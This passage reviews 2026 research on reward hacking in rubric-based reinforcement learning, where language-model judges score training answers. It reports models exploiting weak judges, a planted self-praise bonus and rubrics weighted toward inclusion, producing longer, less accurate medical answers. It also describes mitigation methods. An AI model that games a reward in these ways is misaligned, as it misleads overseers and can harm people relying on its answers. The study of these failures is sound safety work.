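The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence training. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76%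 of science criteria, and the strong judge on 92% in both subjects. Since only the grader differed, any gap between the training score and the panel's score had to come from the judge.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had begun to credit since the last check and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the model's apparent new gains were mistakes by the judge. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. When models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, the share rose by about 25 percentage points, much as it had for the smaller model.

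The effect on quality also showed up on HealthBench, a separate medical test. The model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 under the weak judge, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It reached 0.316 under the strong judge.

The judges typically erred by passing an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, inferring a statement that the answer never made, or accepting a related claim in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong judge, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges similarly giving high scores to empty assurances and generic safety advice when the required content is missing.

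Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of a judge's bias by introducing one. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, while its rubric score without the bonus stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for the model trained without a bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model. Exploitation tended to start earlier when good answers already had the rewarded feature more often than bad ones, probably because rewarding good answers then reinforced the feature too.

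Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without a panel, when training has stopped helping. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to produce those same answers without the rubric. In every run, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. But the method can't reveal a missing criterion, because the answers it uses follow the same incomplete rubric.

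### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps in the rubric by comparing the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model's on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged the answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Both comparisons had a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the panel preferred the trained model when using the rubric and the original when judging without it.

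The judges without a rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The weighting of the rubrics is a likely explanation. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or forbid unwanted content made up 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

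This fits the theorem that optimising an incomplete proxy lowers whatever the proxy omits, although conciseness scores were still well above the bottom of the scale when training ended. The link to factual errors is less direct. For a given prompt, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims, but about the same share of their claims was false. The rating scale counted errors, so the longer answers may have scored lower on correctness mainly because they made more claims.

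The evidence for the mechanism is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the damage disappeared. They also ran each configuration only once. The "rubric-free" judges did have instructions, including one to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which is a reasonable standard but partly predetermines the result.

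The results can also depend heavily on the choice of judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a 4-billion-parameter model, using two judges that saw no rubric. In medicine, the judges preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of the comparisons with a clear winner. In science, one judge preferred it in 1% and the other in 90%. For writing tasks, both almost always preferred the trained model. The evidence of harm is therefore strongest in medicine.

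Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their comparison on HealthBench prompts and found the same pattern with smaller changes. Conciseness fell by 1.38 and the overall rating by 0.24. They suggest the smaller changes fit HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content. But neither the training nor these ratings used those rubrics, so their balance can't explain why the ratings fell less.

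### Written criteria that lose out

Some of the 8.6% did reward accuracy and restraint, so the model may have neglected criteria that were in its rubrics. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) distinguishes imbalance, where the rubric includes a quality but other criteria outweigh it, from absence, where the rubric doesn't include the quality.

They sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. As they trained a 4-billion-parameter model, its total score kept rising but its score for communication style stalled. Because the dimensions overlap, the part of each score that could be predicted from the other dimensions was then removed. The adjusted scores for communication style and factual reliability clearly fell during training. Criteria about conciseness made up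 a third of the weight for communication style, and the model met fewer of them as training went on.

This imbalance can start with the instructions for writing rubrics. The prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a model label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. It lists conciseness as optional, to be included only if brevity is valued.

To correct imbalance, Xia and colleagues use Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), which scores each dimension separately. It normalises each dimension's scores across the answers to a prompt, as GDPO does for separate rewards. It then averages the normalised scores for the dimensions that the prompt's rubric covers, and normalises the result again. Suppose a rubric gives 90% of its weight to content and 10% to style, and the model writes three answers.

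| Answer | Content | Style | Weighted total | FRDA average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough but rambling | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Slightly less thorough, but clear | 0.7 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Thin and rambling | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.82 |

FRDA ranks the second answer above the first, which reverses the ranking by weighted total. It also discards the weights the designers gave each dimension, so safety counts no more than style.

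The next table gives average benchmark scores over the last third of training. It includes rubric dropout, which ignores a random selection of criteria at each step.

| Training | Arena-Hard (chat) | ResearchQA | GPQA Diamond (science) | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Rubric dropout, 50% | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
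| FRDA | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

The ordinary rubric reward improved every score, so an incomplete rubric can still be much better than no training. FRDA did better still while earning almost the same total rubric reward, which suggests that it spread the improvement more evenly rather than just slowing training down. Its largest gain, on GPQA Diamond, is the least certain. That test has only 198 questions, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* the difference between two training methods on it ranged from −5.6 to +6.6 points across three pairs of runs.

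When Xia and colleagues weighted the dimensions equally without normalising them, the Arena-Hard average fell to 64.8, lower than with the ordinary reward, because dimensions with widely spread scores dominated the combined reward.

FRDA can't supply criteria that a rubric lacks, so if nobody wrote any about style, the average doesn't include style. Answers also kept getting longer under FRDA, reaching 4,496 characters at the end of training, compared with 5,180 under the ordinary reward.

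### Changing how the written criteria count

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) drop about 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step. The idea is that a model can't rely on a trick if the criterion it exploits keeps disappearing. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the answers stay comparable.

The experiments used models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini judged their answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, judged them on separate benchmarks. With the full rubric, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. Over the last third of training, the average score from Claude was higher with 50% dropout than without it, at 30.1% versus 28.2% in medicine and 57.4% versus 50.4% in science.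 Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it, and the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

A short calculation shows what dropout can and can't change. Let $\delta_k$ be an answer's result on criterion $k$ minus the group's average, so that the answer's total lead over the group is $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$. If each criterion drops out with probability $f$, the lead on the remaining criteria has

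$$\text{mean } (1-f)\,u \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{variance } f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2.$$

Randomly dropping criteria shrinks every answer's average lead by the same factor, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout favours the same answers on average as the full rubric. It only adds noise, mostly to answers whose lead depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. Dropout therefore can't supply a missing criterion, and if every criterion in the rubric rewards including something, every random selection of them will too.

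Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If three criteria state the same requirement, 50% dropout removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a version that drops similar criteria together, and it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain came from medicine with the 4-billion-parameter model, the only setting they ran twice. Ordinary dropout scored 26.2% in one run there and 23.1% in the other, and in the earlier pair of runs it scored higher than the grouped version. Differences of two or three points between single runs are therefore weak evidence, though the 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to variation between runs.

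*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum itself, because an answer can miss the most important point and make up the lost score with easy extras. Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, three about urgency and seven about home care. An answer that meets every criterion except the one about when to go to hospital scores 0.9.

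Its method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group counts only if all of its criteria hold:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_j \tilde w_j \prod_{k \in I_j} q_k}{\sum_j \tilde w_j}$$

Here $I_j$ is the set of criteria in group $j$, $\tilde w_j$ is their combined weight, and $q_k$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $k$. The answer to the parent now gets nothing for urgency and scores 0.7. The score is still fairly high because extras can make up for a failed group, though not for a failed criterion within a group.

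The experiments measured coverage (the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each prompt) and appropriateness (the score on general, physician-written criteria not used in training). A 4-billion-parameter model had these average scores over three runs of each training method.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
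| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the same list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The paper disputes Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, because regrouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that summing the criteria causes part of the loss, but missing criteria could still account for much of the rest. A single overall score worked as well as ProRubric, as did a version that gave partial credit within each group. The benefit seems to come from having the judge consider criteria together, and such a judge may also apply standards that aren't on the list.

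Grouping alone can't add a new criterion, but ProRubric also has a language model write a failure clause for each group, which can add requirements. Each clause describes something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains. When the researchers inserted an unnecessary high-risk medical test into answers, the weighted sum rose by 0.3 points, while ProRubric's reward fell by 5.8. In training, removing the clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

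The same paper also fine-tuned the model on an existing collection of answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3. Choosing the best of six optimises for the rubric far less than hundreds of training steps do, but these answers did not come from the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimising less.

### Adding what the rubric leaves out

Supplying a missing criterion takes information from outside the rubric. Xia and colleagues get it from a preference model, which gives each answer a single score for how much people would like it. That score partly repeats what the rubric already measures, so their second method, Residual Semantic Dimension Completion (RSDC), keeps only the part that the rubric doesn't explain. With scores standardised within each group, the new component is

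$$u = \frac{v - \beta^\top a}{\tau},$$

where $v$ is the preference score, $a$ lists the rubric's dimension scores, $\beta^\top a$ is the best linear prediction of $v$ from them, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of what remains.

Suppose a rubric covers only content, and content has a correlation of 0.6 with the preference score. RSDC gives an answer one standard deviation above average on both a score of $(1-0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$. An answer with the same preference score but average content gets $1/0.8 = 1.25$, because something outside the rubric must have made it likeable. RSDC also removes the overlap between the rubric's own dimensions, then averages everything with equal weights.

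Training with the ordinary rubric reward gave an average Arena-Hard score of 67.4 late in training, compared with 77.1 for the preference score alone, 78.1 for their sum and 79.6 for RSDC. Most of the improvement therefore came from the preference model, and removing the overlap added about 1.5 points over the sum. Arena-Hard scores are also based on which answer a judge prefers, which suits a model trained on preferences. Xia and colleagues tested RSDC only on chat because they had no ready-made preference models for medicine or science.

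RSDC can reward a quality that the rubric omits, as long as that quality affects the preference model's score. It can't identify the quality, and it also passes on the preference model's biases. For example, if the preference model gives confident language higher scores and the rubric doesn't mention confidence, RSDC will reward confidence.

Rezaei and colleagues instead write new criteria during training. For each prompt, a language model compares eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version, and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into about eight weighted criteria. One of these was to avoid listing too many things, the fault Mahmoud and colleagues later observed. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way won 55.0% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark, compared with 46.4% for one trained on the human-written rubrics alone. After adjustment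 for length, the win rates were 30.4% and 28.0%, so longer answers may explain much of the difference.

Criteria written this way can catch faults that appear only as the model changes, but the comparison can miss a fault that both answers share. For example, if the earlier version is from one step ago, a slow drift towards longer answers may hardly show. *EvoRubric* (2026) also adds criteria during training, but it keeps the original rubric fixed and drops added ones that no longer distinguish between answers. *MetaRubric* revises criteria when the model's errors reveal a problem, but it keeps the original rubric's intended requirements, so the revisions mostly clarify them.

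Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, repair the rubric before training begins. In each round of their method, RubricArmor, one language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. A separate judge checks that the answer has a serious fault, and another model revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. A reviewer then checks that the revision kept the valid criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

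In one example, a rubric checks that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia passes. The repair adds the missing check. In another, a criterion requires a definition of convergence without specifying what the definition must contain, so a wrong definition passes. The repair specifies the required content.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Scoring with rubrics that a language model wrote in one attempt identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

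Training three models on 2,000 prompts with the repaired rubrics also gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. A 3-billion-parameter model had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval score of 24.3% with the repaired rubrics, compared with 18.2% with the one-attempt rubrics and 22.8% with the best competitor. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the repaired rubrics led the best competitor by only 0.3 points.

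RubricArmor can add a criterion that nobody wrote, but only if the attacking model generates the fault and the judge detects it. Repairing a rubric to address an invented fault can make it worse. When the attacker only described possible faults and the system repaired the rubric without confirming them in a real answer, accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons fell from 74.7% to 69.1%.
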